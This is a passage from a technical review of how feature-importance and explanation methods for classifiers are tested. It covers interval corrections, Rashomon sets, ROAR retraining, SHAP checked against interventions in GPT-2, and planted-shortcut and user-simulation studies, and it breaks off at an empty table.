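Here k is the number of models, s_d is the score from model d, s̄ is the average score, and c is the number of test cases divided by the number of training cases. Setting c to 0 gives the ordinary formula, under which the width of the interval shrinks towards zero as k grows, even though no new data have been collected. With 15 models, each trained on two thirds of the data and tested on the rest, c is 0.5, and the corrected interval is almost three times as wide as the uncorrected one.

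In simulations, Golchian and Wright found that uncorrected intervals generally contained the true value far too rarely. Missing data made this worse if they filled each gap with a single guess, because the calculation then treated guesses as observations. Filling the gaps many times with different plausible values usually brought the share of intervals containing the true value close to 95%. The filling method can also bias the importance score. When they deleted 40% of the values in a dataset of 1,599 red wines and filled the gaps with averages, the importance of alcohol for predicting quality fell drastically. The squared error of the predictions rose only from 0.41 to 0.48, so someone checking only the error could have missed the change in importance.

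An interval that excludes zero can still lead to a wrong conclusion about the data. *xplainfi* gives an example with four features, z1 to z4, in which the label is 2 · z1 + z3 plus noise. The feature z2 is correlated with z1 (0.8) but has no effect of its own, and z4 is unrelated to everything. With boosted trees, the corrected interval for the permutation score of z2 ran from 0.0005 to 0.0017. The trained models do use z2 a little, but z2 adds no information about the label once z1 is known. A test of conditional importance did not flag z2 (p = 0.11), though it used a random forest instead of boosted trees.

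The retraining test in the same example failed in a more surprising way. It gave z4, which is pure noise, a p-value of about 10⁻³³. A p-value is the chance of a result at least this extreme if the feature had no importance. The likely cause is a default setting of the forest, which considers two features at each split when there are four features but only one when there are three. This makes the retrained forest slightly worse whichever feature is removed, and the test had enough cases to detect that small difference.

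Testing many features creates false alarms even when each test works properly. With 100 useless features and a 5% threshold, about five will look important by chance. For exploratory work, *xplainfi* recommends limiting the expected share of false alarms among the flagged features. For studies meant to confirm a finding, it recommends the stricter standard of limiting the chance of even one false alarm.

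### Direction, fidelity and stability

Even a precise importance score doesn't show whether a feature raises or lowers the output. In *φ-Table*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) therefore add columns to a SHAP ranking. They select the features with the highest mean absolute SHAP values and use them in a linear regression fitted to the model's outputs. The table reports each feature's coefficient with an interval, the fidelity of the regression, and how much the coefficients change when they redraw the cases and refit the regression. They designed the table for models that predict a number.

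A feature can be important without having an overall direction. In the card example, the amount has the same SHAP score as the card type, but its coefficient would be 0 because its effects cancel. With enough payments, the interval around that coefficient would be very narrow, so a narrow interval doesn't rule out cancelling effects. The fidelity column would still be a warning sign, because a linear regression on the amount and the card type would reproduce none of the variation in the outputs.

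On data from a power plant, the regression had a fidelity of 0.98, and every selected feature had a clear direction. On bicycle rentals, the fidelity was 0.40, and the intervals of 36% of the selected features included zero. On California house prices, the fidelity was fairly high, at about 0.78, but redrawing the cases changed the coefficients by an average of 65% of their original size. High fidelity therefore doesn't guarantee that the directions are repeatable. They often vary when features are correlated, because the regression can shift weight from one feature to another.

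These intervals treat both the model and the list of selected features as fixed. Kim and colleagues warn that the intervals don't account for the ranking step, so another sample might put different features in the table. The intervals also can't show how the coefficients would change if someone retrained the model.

### Equally accurate models with different features

In the three-feature example, x1 · x3 and x2 · x3 are equally accurate but use different features. Breiman named this situation the Rashomon effect in 2001, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. A Rashomon set contains every model, of some stated kind, whose loss is nearly as low as that of the best one:

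loss(f) ≤ (1 + ε) × loss(best model)

In *CASHomon Sets*, Ewald, Binder and colleagues (2026) examined such sets with ε = 0.05. One of their datasets was COMPAS, which researchers use to predict whether criminal defendants will reoffend. For each model, they scaled the permutation scores so that the most important feature scored 1. Among small decision trees alone, the scores of two features about earlier offences ranged from 0 to 1. An auditor could therefore report that such a feature was the most important or that it didn't matter, depending on which nearly optimal tree they picked.

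The scores changed again when other kinds of model, including neural networks and boosted trees, were added. One of the two features had a score near 0 or near 1 in most of the small trees, but between 0.25 and 0.6 in most models in the mixed set. The models in the mixed set were also more accurate on average. Even a report that covers every good tree can therefore be a poor guide to how other good models use the data.

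*SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) measured how well a ranking from the single best tree matches one from 10,000 nearly optimal trees. It used Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. τ was 0.71 on a diabetes dataset, 0.02 on one about steel annealing and −0.22 on one about bank customers. Using the best 100 trees instead of one raised these values to 0.89, 0.59 and 0.64.

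*Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) describes how researchers have reported the range or the whole distribution of a feature's importance over a Rashomon set. They can also look for features that rank above others in every good model.

In ordinary work, people retrain on slightly different data rather than search for alternative models. Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025), in *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, studied how this affects feature rankings. They randomly split public datasets into training and test cases 100 times, trained models on each split, and compared the top-ranked features. They ranked features by methods that included regression coefficients, permutation importance, Shapley values and several scores for neural networks. Their main measure of agreement takes the share of features that two rankings have in common in the top one, the top two and so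 on, and averages these shares.

The rankings were often unstable, and less stable than the predictions. On a DNA dataset, permutation importance with a random forest scored above 0.9 for stability, while every other method scored below 0.3. No method was consistently the most stable, and different methods often gave different rankings for the same data. Simple models did not always give more stable rankings than complicated ones.

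Gan and colleagues found no general association between accuracy and stability. On several datasets, methods with similar accuracy differed greatly in how stable their rankings were. A developer therefore can't use high accuracy as evidence that the ranking would stay similar after retraining. Stability is not evidence of correctness either, since a method that always listed the features in alphabetical order would be perfectly stable.

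This instability undermines claims about the data. If one good model depends on x1 and another on x2, a scientist can't determine from either model alone which measurement is related to the disease. But a claim about one deployed model can still be correct. If a hospital uses the model x1 · x3, the model's output depends on x1, even if an equally accurate model ignores x1. Likewise, two rankings in the stability study could differ because their models differ, and each could be correct for its own model. The hospital has to check the claim again whenever it retrains the model.

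### Explaining one averaged model

People who want to learn about the data often train many models and average their importance scores. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* recommends averaging the models' predictions and then explaining the combined model. For classifiers, this means averaging the predicted probabilities.

The argument depends on excess risk, which is how much higher a model's expected loss is than that of the best possible model. The excess risks of the models with and without feature j both affect a retraining score:

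estimated score = true score + excess risk without j − excess risk with all features + sampling error

Averaging the scores of many models reduces the sampling error but doesn't change their average excess risk. Averaging their predictions can reduce the excess risk. Suppose the best prediction for a case is 0.5, and two models predict 0.3 and 0.7. Each has a squared distance of 0.04 from the best prediction, so the average distance is also 0.04, but the average of their predictions is exactly 0.5. By Jensen's inequality, the averaged model's excess risk is no higher than the average of the individual models' excess risks for any convex loss, such as squared error.

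The gain is larger when the models differ more. For squared error, the paper derives that combining B models multiplies the error in the retraining score by

ρ + (1 − ρ)/B

apart from sampling error, where ρ is the correlation between the models' outputs. With ten models and a correlation of 0.5, the error falls to 55% of what it would be after averaging the scores. With a correlation of 0.95, it falls only to about 95%.

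In simulations with 20 features, explaining the combined model gave more accurate importance scores from retraining and SAGE, and separated relevant features from irrelevant ones more reliably. It made little difference for ordinary and conditional permutation importance. Both methods compare the same model's loss before and after changing the inputs, so most of the model's excess risk cancels out.

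The paper also reports a test on 46,382 participants in the UK Biobank, a large health study, in which models predicted body mass index from blood proteins. A combination of ten models explained 62% of the variance, compared with an average of 54% for the individual models. Explaining the combination gave clear importance to two proteins that earlier research had linked to insulin and body fat. When the researchers instead averaged the individual models' importance scores, the error bars for these proteins largely overlapped zero. The agreement with earlier research supports the combined result but doesn't prove it, because the true importance scores in these data are unknown.

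However, explaining the combined model can mislead someone studying a deployed classifier. Averaging x1 · x3 and x2 · x3 gives a model that uses both x1 and x2, although each original model ignores one of them. If only x1 · x3 is deployed, scores from the combined model would wrongly suggest that a broken x2 sensor could change the deployed model's output.

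## Testing a conclusion by changing the inputs

If a classifier depends on certain features, changing them should affect its output more than changing other features does. Researchers test this by removing the top-ranked features and measuring how far the predicted probability falls, or by keeping only those features and measuring how much of the prediction remains. Sarpong and Commey call the first test comprehensiveness and the second sufficiency, which are the usual names. As in the tests on image concepts, "sufficiency" has a weaker meaning here than in a formal proof.

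A ranking can pass the test of keeping the top features but fail the test of removing them, or vice versa. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 when a or b is 1, and both are 1 in the case at hand. Keeping only a preserves the output, but removing only a doesn't change it because b is still 1. If the classifier instead needs both a and b to be 1, keeping only a fails to preserve the output, and removing only a changes it.

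Chowdhury, Mustafa and colleagues (2025), in *A unified framework for evaluating robustness of Machine Learning Interpretability*, define similar scores for single features. The necessity score is the share of changes to a feature's value that change the output. For the sufficiency score, they copy the feature's value from a reference case into cases with a different output, and count how often the output changes to match the reference case's. On records of drilled oil and gas prospects, they found that features LIME or SHAP ranked higher weren't always more necessary or more sufficient.

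In the three-feature example, with 111 as the reference case, copying x1 = 1 into the three cases with output 0 switches the output of one of them. Copying x3 = 1 also switches one, and copying both switches all three. But the case that switches when only x1 is copied becomes 101, an input that never occurs in the data.

### Blanking and building images

Guo and colleagues used both kinds of test in 2018 to check the pixels that their mixture of regressions ranked highest. They trained one neural network on MNIST digits and others on Fashion-MNIST clothing, and tested each class separately. Guo and colleagues call an image positive if the network assigns it to the class in question, and negative otherwise. The procedure was:

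1. Draw a random 30% of the training images.
2. In the positive images, blank the 50 most important pixels for the class.
3. In the negative images, set the same pixels to their average values among the positive images.
4. Record the share of images that the network now assigns to the class.
5. Do the same with 50 randomly chosen pixels.

They also used 75, 100, 125 and 150 pixels, and repeated the whole process 50 times. Step 2 tests whether the network needs these pixels to recognise a three, for example, and step 3 tests whether adding them to a seven makes the network classify it as a three.

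Changing the top 50 or 75 pixels had a large effect on the classifications, while changing the same number of random pixels had no significant effect. The 95% confidence intervals for the two effects did not overlap. Guo and colleagues describe these pixels as around 9% of the image, but 50 of 784 pixels is 6.4% and 75 is 9.6%.

They then built new images by giving the top pixels values typical of the intended class and the remaining pixels random values. With 50 top pixels, the networks assigned about half of the images to the intended class, and more than half for some classes. The networks almost never did so for images built around random pixels, even with 150 pixels filled. (The paper describes these baseline images in two ways, once as random in every pixel and once as having 50 to 150 random pixels filled in.) In 2017, Guo and colleagues had made similar images by giving random values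 to the important pixels. Many did not look like digits, but the network assigned them to the intended classes with close to 100% confidence.

### Swapping one word

In the 2017 paper, Guo and colleagues also altered a newsgroup post about heat sinks that ends with a joke about MS-DOS and Windows. A random forest and a support vector machine both classified the post as about IBM PC hardware. The mixture had ranked "dos" among the top four words for that class in both models, so the researchers replaced it with words the mixture had linked to Mac hardware. The table gives each model's confidence, in percent, that the post is about IBM PCs.

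| Word in place of "dos" | Random forest | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|
| "dos" (unchanged) | 94.20 | 93.47 |
| "mac" | 10.80 | 0.01 |
| "apple" | 13.00 | 1.72 |
| "quadra" | 16.60 | 0.41 |
| "Macintosh" | 58.00 | 0.24 |
| "edu" | 19.70 | 60.47 |

The last two rows are the most informative, though Guo and colleagues don't comment on them. The mixture listed "edu" as a top Mac word only for the forest, and "Macintosh" only for the support vector machine. Each word had a much larger effect on the model whose list included it. This difference is evidence that the lists describe the individual models, because a list that only described Mac posts could not have predicted it.

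But this test used a single post and no neutral replacement such as "table". Each swap removes "dos" and adds a Mac word, so the fall from 94.20% to 10.80% combines two effects. Based on the "Macintosh" row, losing "dos" explains at most about 36 of the 83 points lost with "mac", provided "Macintosh" does not itself push the forest towards "IBM PC".

### Why random pixels are easy to beat

The digit tests have no comparison as informative as the one between "edu" and "Macintosh". Their baseline is random pixels, and most pixels in an MNIST image are black. On average, about 81% of an image is empty background, according to *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (2023). *A high-bias, low-variance introduction to Machine Learning for physicists* (2018) explains that the digits were scaled to fit a 20 × 20 pixel box and centred in a 28 × 28 image, so about half of the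 image is margin. *Mini-batch learning of exponential family finite mixture models* (2019) counts 65 pixels that are black in all 70,000 images.

Blanking a black pixel doesn't change the image. An average image has about 147 inked pixels, so blanking 50 random pixels removes ink from only about 9. If the 50 top-ranked pixels all lie on the digit, blanking them removes about a third of its inked pixels. The difference in classifications could therefore come mostly from how much ink was removed.

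Guo and colleagues don't discuss this problem, and one reviewer of their paper accepted that the comparison had confirmed their reasoning on both datasets. A harder test would use a ranking made without the classifier, such as the 50 pixels that are brightest on average in images of threes. Blanking those pixels would damage most threes, and adding them to a seven would draw a faint three over it, so almost any good classifier would probably respond to both changes. If this ranking did as well as the mixture's, the experiment would show only that threes are recognisable by their shape, not that the mixture had identified anything particular to this network.

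Guo and colleagues compared their method with LIME and SHAP only on explanations of single predictions. They took 10,000 random images, kept the 20 segments each method ranked highest (10 for ImageNet photographs), and blanked the rest. The table shows the percentage of these images that the networks still classified correctly.

| Images | Mixture | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 99.95 | 94.10 |
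| Fashion-MNIST | 100 | 98.32 | 90.10 |
| ImageNet | 85.6 | 66.05 | 14.20 |

The mixture was clearly better on photographs and practically tied with LIME on digits. These results don't show whether its global pixel lists are better than lists made by averaging LIME or SHAP scores over many images, which would have been the natural comparison.

The 50 repetitions don't address these problems either. A 30% draw from MNIST's 60,000 training images contains about 1,800 of each digit, so the confidence intervals would be narrow in any case. The repetitions show that the difference doesn't come from a lucky choice of images, but they all used training images, the same classifier and the same pixel list.

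The altered images are also off-distribution, since no training image contains a three with 50 pixels missing, a seven with a grey three on top, or a digit surrounded by noise. Blanking random pixels controls for this only slightly, because most of those pixels are already black and the image barely changes. The experiments are therefore good evidence that the networks' outputs depend on the named pixels for some possible images, but weaker evidence of how much those pixels matter in ordinary ones.

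### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much unfamiliar inputs can lower a network's accuracy. (This is Sara Hooker, not the Hooker of Hooker and Mentch.) They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a standard network, ResNet-50, fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. So about 63 of the 76 lost points were lost because the images were unfamiliar, not because information was missing.

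Their remedy is called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Use the method under test to score every pixel of every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-scoring pixels in each image, for example the top 50%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. The lower the accuracy, the better the scores.

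Hooker and colleagues tested 18 scoring methods on three collections of photographs. They made 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each. Three common methods, including plain gradients, did worse than random scores on every collection. They were also no better than an edge detector, which doesn't use the network. Two methods that square or take the variance of many noisy heat maps did far better than random scores. Researchers have since widely adopted the idea, and *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists ten papers that retrain models for this purpose.

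### What retraining stops measuring

Like other retraining scores, ROAR measures the information left in the data rather than what the original classifier used, so it can miss a feature that has a copy, such as x1. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model isn't the one being explained, and that accuracy may not fall until every redundant copy is removed. They recommend removing features in several stages and looking for sudden drops in accuracy.

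Hooker and colleagues' demonstration of why retraining is needed also shows a drawback of retraining. They generated data with 16 features that share a source of noise, only 4 of which also contain a signal about the label. They then removed the features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 that have no signal. Without retraining, a linear model quickly lost accuracy, which made this ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held until all 12 were gone. Hooker and colleagues concluded that the test without retraining had produced the wrong result.

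But a linear model trained on such data can use features without any signal to cancel the noise. Imagine three microphones in a room with a voice z and a hum h, which are independent and equally strong:

A = z + h
B = z + 2h
C = h

A classifier predicts whether z is positive by computing A − C, which equals z. Microphone C picks up no voice, yet the classifier depends on it. If C breaks and returns 0, the classifier computes z + h instead, and its accuracy falls from 100% to 75% when both sounds follow a normal distribution centred on zero. A retrained classifier can compute 2A − B, which also equals z, so C would have no importance under ROAR. That result is useful for deciding which microphones to buy, but not for keeping the existing classifier running.

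ROAR scores can also reward heat maps for their shape. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred heat maps before using them. Blurring uses neither the image nor the network, so it can't add information about the network. It nevertheless improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. A blurred map removes solid patches, and a network finds it harder to do without a patch than without scattered pixels, whose neighbours look similar. On a collection of bird photographs, Song and colleagues compared two removal patterns that have nothing to do with any model:

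| Share of image removed | Accuracy, scattered random pixels | Accuracy, one random rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

These figures come from retrained networks, but they suggest another problem with the digit tests. The mixture's penalty favours groups of correlated pixels, which are usually adjacent, whereas the baseline pixels were scattered.

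The shape of the holes left by removed pixels can also reveal the class, as Rong and coworkers showed in 2022 in work that Song and colleagues cite. This would be especially serious for lists like the mixture's, which differ from class to class. If someone blanked one set of pixels in every image of a three and another set in every image of an eight, a retrained network could learn to recognise the holes. Avoiding this would require blanking the same pixels in all images.

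In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) investigated why respectable methods do worse than random under ROAR, a result they reproduced on MNIST and two other datasets. They attribute it to the signs of the scores. A pixel that supports "eight" more than "three" can get a negative score in an image of a three. ROAR removes the pixels with the highest scores first, so this pixel stays. In images of eights, the same pixel has a high positive score, so ROAR removes it. Its presence then becomes a reliable sign of a three, which the retrained network can use.

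An alternative test keeps the top-ranked pixels instead of removing them, and retrains only the network's last layer. Because the earlier layers don't change, the results better reflect the original network. The test is also about 100 times faster than retraining the whole network on the kept pixels. Integrated gradients beat two other methods on all three collections in this test, but on a newer type of network trained on ImageNet it was almost indistinguishable from random.

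Cai and colleagues justify the new test partly by noting that it ranks integrated gradients first, as they expected from theory. This is a weak argument, because such a test is meant to check whether methods with good theory work in practice. Hooker and colleagues had also tried keeping pixels and retraining the whole network, and found that this barely distinguished the methods.

### Scores against direct interventions

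Changing features inside a network avoids blanked pixels altogether. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) did this with GPT-2 Small, an early language model, in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second model that represents the network's internal activity as a list of features, in this case 32,768, few of which are active at once.

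They trained two small classifiers, a logistic regression and a neural network, to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative using these features, then calculated SHAP scores for both. For the intervention, they increased one feature at a time inside GPT-2 and measured how much this changed the likelihood of "wonderful" relative to "awful" as the next word. They did this for 116 features that were active in at least 5% of sentences and had a nonzero weight in the logistic regression.

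The table shows rank correlations between the scores and the measured effects, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Unlike "size", "direction" takes into account whether a feature made "wonderful" more or less likely.

| Classifier and score | Size | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, SHAP | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| Logistic regression, its own weights | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Neural network, SHAP | 0.28 | −0.16 |
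| Neural network, integrated gradients | 0.28 | −0.05 |

The SHAP scores gave some indication of which features had large effects, but no indication of the direction of those effects. For the neural network, SHAP and two gradient methods agreed with each other (correlations of 0.42 to 0.80) much better than they agreed with the interventions. Agreement between methods is therefore poor evidence that any of them is right.

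Xie and Al-Moubayed also compared averaged SHAP scores with scores for individual sentences by switching features off in 100 sentences. Among active features, the single-sentence scores correlated weakly and positively with the direction of a feature's effect (0.14 for the logistic regression and 0.09 for the neural network), while the averages correlated negatively (−0.31 and −0.44). The averages indicated the size of the effect at least as well as the single-sentence scores did, and clearly better for the neural network. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that averaging destroys information about direction.

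Their formula suggests a more basic reason. For the logistic regression, the averaged score of feature j is

w_j × (average of feature j in 2,000 test sentences − its average in 100 reference sentences)

where w_j is the feature's weight. Both groups of sentences are random samples from the same dataset, so the signed average cancels as in the three-feature example, apart from sampling error, and its sign is a matter of chance. The weights themselves have meaningful signs, which fits with their correlation of 0.41 with direction. And since all 100 sentences were compared with the same averages, one accident of sampling could have made the correlations consistently negative. The experiment doesn't test the more common mean absolute SHAP value.

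The modest correlations for size don't prove that the SHAP scores misdescribe the small classifiers either, because the interventions measure GPT-2. A feature may help a classifier recognise a positive review even if GPT-2 doesn't use it to choose the next word. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this comparison because people use such scores to make claims about the language model.

They also tested sentence pairs with known edits. In 100 pairs, they added a short clause with a sentiment word to a neutral sentence, and in another 100 they deleted the only sentiment word. They then measured how often SHAP ranked a feature that the edit had changed above one that it hadn't. It did so 79% of the time for additions but only 52% for deletions, where guessing gives 50%. GPT-2's preference still moved in the expected direction in 77% of the deletions, so the failure wasn't simply due to GPT-2 ignoring the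 missing word.

### Designing a sound test

Suppose a developer claims that a digit classifier recognises threes mainly by 50 specific pixels. The developer should test this claim on images that were not used to train the classifier or choose the pixels. Xie and Al-Moubayed, for example, used 47,144 sentences to train their classifiers, 10,102 to select features, and a separate 10,103 for the SHAP scores and interventions.

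The replacements should look plausible, so instead of blanking the 50 pixels, the developer could fill them in from other images that match the surrounding pixels. But a good match may redraw the missing stroke, just as conditional replacement leaves x1 unchanged when x2 is an exact copy. A small effect would then mean only that the neighbouring pixels contain the same information. It is safer to report results for both plausible and blank replacements, and to measure the damage done by the replacement procedure itself. Xie and Al-Moubayed passed GPT-2's activity through the autoencoder without changing any feature, and measured every effect against that baseline.

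The baseline pixels should match the named pixels in number, in how much ink they usually contain, and in how tightly they cluster. Shifting the same 50 pixels slightly to one side keeps their shape but may change how much ink they contain. Another useful baseline is the list that the same method produces for a second classifier trained on the same images. As with "edu" and "Macintosh", each list should have the larger effect on its own classifier. If the two lists affect both classifiers equally, the method may have found only what threes look like.

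The developer should also compare the named pixels with the same number of top-ranked pixels from other rankings, including those based on mean absolute SHAP values, permutation importance and average brightness. Testing several numbers of pixels, both by removing them and by keeping only them, prevents the developer from reporting only the setting in which the favoured ranking performs best.

Finally, before running the test, the developer should write down what result would count against the claim. In one of their checks, Xie and Al-Moubayed tested whether the top features merely detect sentiment words. They decided in advance that a correlation of 0.25 or more would be strong evidence that the features do, and found 0.06.

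A surrogate allows an even more precise prediction. In a linear regression fitted to the classifier's log-odds, blanking a set of pixels should lower the log-odds by

Σ_l β_l x_l

where the sum runs over the blanked pixels, β_l is the coefficient of pixel l and x_l is its original value. Guo and colleagues could have calculated this for every image, but reported only how often the classification changed. Suppose the log-odds for a three are 4.6, a probability of 0.99, and the regression predicts a fall of 3. The probability should then drop to 0.83, and the classifier should still accept the image. If the log-odds actually fall by 6, the probability drops to 0.20 and the classifier rejects it. A comparison with random pixels would count that as a success for the surrogate, although its prediction was wrong by a factor of two.

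## Testing whether a conclusion foretells the classifier's errors

A developer also wants to know how the classifier will handle new cases, especially which ones it will get wrong. Some conclusions have correctly predicted a classifier's errors. Ribeiro and colleagues found that their newsgroup classifier relied on header words, which implied that it would do badly on web pages, and it did. But these successes don't show how often a method misses a flaw, because nobody knows all the flaws of an ordinary classifier. Researchers therefore train classifiers with a known flaw and check whether explanation methods reveal it.

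### Planted shortcuts

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted shortcuts in classifiers of hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs. The shortcut was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background, and it appeared with only one class. For example, they put the tag on the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty.

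To confirm that a classifier had learned the shortcut, they added the shortcut to images the classifier had assigned to other classes and counted how many it then assigned to the class paired with the shortcut. They called a classifier flawed if more than 85% switched to that class, and normal if fewer than 10% did so for every class and all three shortcuts.

They then made heat maps for images with the tag and compared them with an ideal map that marks only the tag. The table shows how similar the maps were, on a scale where 1 means identical and two random images score close to 0. Gradient maps score each pixel by how fast the output changes with it, and the other methods are variations on this.

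| Heat map | Hand X-rays, flawed | Hand X-rays, normal | Dogs, flawed | Dogs, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

On the dog photographs, the maps highlighted the tag almost as strongly when the classifier did not rely on it as when it did. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the classifier uses it. All the methods did poorly at revealing the blurred background.

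A developer who doesn't suspect a tag may have only untagged images. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of flawed and normal classifiers on such images and concluded that the maps didn't reveal the shortcut. When the shortcut was a tag on hand X-rays, the similarity between the two classifiers' maps was 0.75 with guided backpropagation but only 0.35 to 0.39 with the other methods. The low figures are hard to interpret, since two normal networks trained separately would also produce somewhat different maps. Even if the difference were real, the developer couldn't tell from it what the shortcut was.

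TCAV, which tests a classifier's sensitivity to a chosen concept, detected the tag and the stripes when someone tested for them, and it raised no false alarms about normal classifiers. It detected the blur poorly even when someone tested for it. When the tests covered only medical concepts, the scores of flawed and normal classifiers were statistically indistinguishable.

The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend using a dog classifier. They told only some of the participants about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median answers, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

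| Shown to participants | Not told, normal | Not told, flawed | Told, normal | Told, flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only participants who had been told about shortcuts and shown TCAV scores rejected the flawed classifier. Heat maps and TCAV made uninformed participants a little more doubtful, but a median of 3 would not stop anyone from using the classifier. The students who noticed snow in the wolf experiment had an easier task, because the snow was plainly visible in their pictures.

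*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts. It also compares explanations of models with and without the shortcut. A developer usually has no shortcut-free model to compare against, so a measurable difference may not help in practice.

### Finding and removing shortcuts

The April 2026 *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* used much less data and also tried to repair the classifiers. It had five tasks:

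- judging the brightness of a small square, with the brightness of the background as the shortcut
- recognising smiles, with the opacity of a watermark as the shortcut
- recognising blond hair, with gender as the shortcut
- recognising breast cancer in tissue images from two hospitals, with each hospital's typical colouring as the shortcut
- telling early from growing ovarian follicles, with size as the shortcut

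In the symmetric version of the first four tasks, the shortcut agreed with the label in 98% of the 800 training images. The exceptions came from two groups, such as smiling people with a faint watermark, with 8 images in each. An asymmetric version had only one such group. The follicle images kept their natural imbalance.

In the symmetric version, the smile classifier was right on 94% of validation images, which had the same imbalance as the training images. On a test set with equal groups, it was right on 51.3% of images overall and 7.3% in its worst group. The cancer classifier's accuracy fell from 99% to 55.3%. Anyone who knew about the shortcuts could have predicted these failures, which did not show in the validation accuracy.

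The researchers then used SpRAy, which groups similar heat maps, to find the images that went against the shortcut. This worked reliably only for the squares. For smiles, SpRAy assigned 30 images to one of the small groups, but only 20% of them belonged there. It produced no usable groups for hair colour. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so the researchers marked clusters by hand on plots. They doubted that someone unaware of the shortcut could have done the same.

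Some of these failures may be due to the scoring. In the tissue images, SpRAy grouped pictures by a black bar that happened to appear in only one class. In the hair images, it often grouped them by background colour, which, according to the study, may also have been correlated with the label. Both could be real shortcuts that nobody planted, but a test scored only on the planted shortcut counts them as misses.

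Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, describe a method that doesn't require anyone to name the shortcut, called counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD):

1. A generative model changes an image slightly until the classifier changes its answer.
2. A teacher, who knows the subject but needn't know about machine learning, decides whether the right answer has also changed.
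3. If it hasn't, the new image is an error of the classifier. It goes into the training data with the correct label.
4. The classifier trains again on the enlarged data.

For example, if darkening a watermark changes the classifier's prediction from "not smiling" to "smiling" while the mouth stays the same, the teacher can see both the error and its cause. The share of changes the teacher accepts is also an estimate of how well the classifier will generalise, and it requires no labels for the shortcut.

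The reproducibility study compared CFKD with four other repairs, all of which require information on which images contain the shortcut. DFR retrains the last layer on equal numbers of images from each group. Group DRO gives more weight to groups with high losses. P-ClArC removes the shortcut's direction from the network's activations, and RR-ClArC penalises sensitivity to that direction. The table shows percentage accuracy, averaged over the four groups, when these methods used the true group labels. The first four rows use the symmetric versions.

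| Task | No repair | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
| Smiles | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
| Blond hair | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
| Cancer | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Cancer, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 79.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 82.7 |

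CFKD was best in six of the nine settings tested, but it did not improve average accuracy on the asymmetric cancer images, where accuracy in the worst group fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. Its teacher was a model trained on balanced data, which a developer with a biased dataset wouldn't have, so a human expert would have to be the teacher instead. Ole Delzer and Sidney Bender, who carried out the study, also helped develop CFKD.

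The other repairs depend on an accurate account of the shortcut. With SpRAy's labels instead of the true ones, RR-ClArC reached only 68.8% on follicles, worse than no repair. The validation sets contributed to such swings, because the researchers used them to choose between versions of a repaired classifier and most had only two images in each small group.

### Asking people to predict the output

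Simulation tests measure whether an explanation helps someone predict a classifier's output, so they are more general than planted shortcuts, which test whether a method reveals one particular flaw. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran simulation tests on two classifiers with 32 undergraduates who had studied computer science or statistics. One classifier labeled film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

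In the forward test, participants studied 16 cases with the classifier's predictions, then predicted its output for new cases. They then studied the same 16 cases with explanations and repeated the predictions. In the counterfactual test, they saw a case and the classifier's output, and predicted the output for an altered version of the case. They did this once without and once with an explanation of the original output.

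Any improvement should therefore come from the explanations. Hase and Bansal also made sure that the classifier was wrong on half of the cases in the forward test. Otherwise, someone could correctly predict 90% of the outputs of a classifier with 90% accuracy just by giving the right answers, without knowing anything about its errors.

The table shows how many percentage points participants gained from explanations. The first two columns combine both tests, and the last two combine both datasets. Anchor gives a rule that almost guarantees the prediction. The prototype method shows a similar known case, and the decision boundary method shows a series of edits that would change the output.

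| Explanation | Film reviews | Census records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
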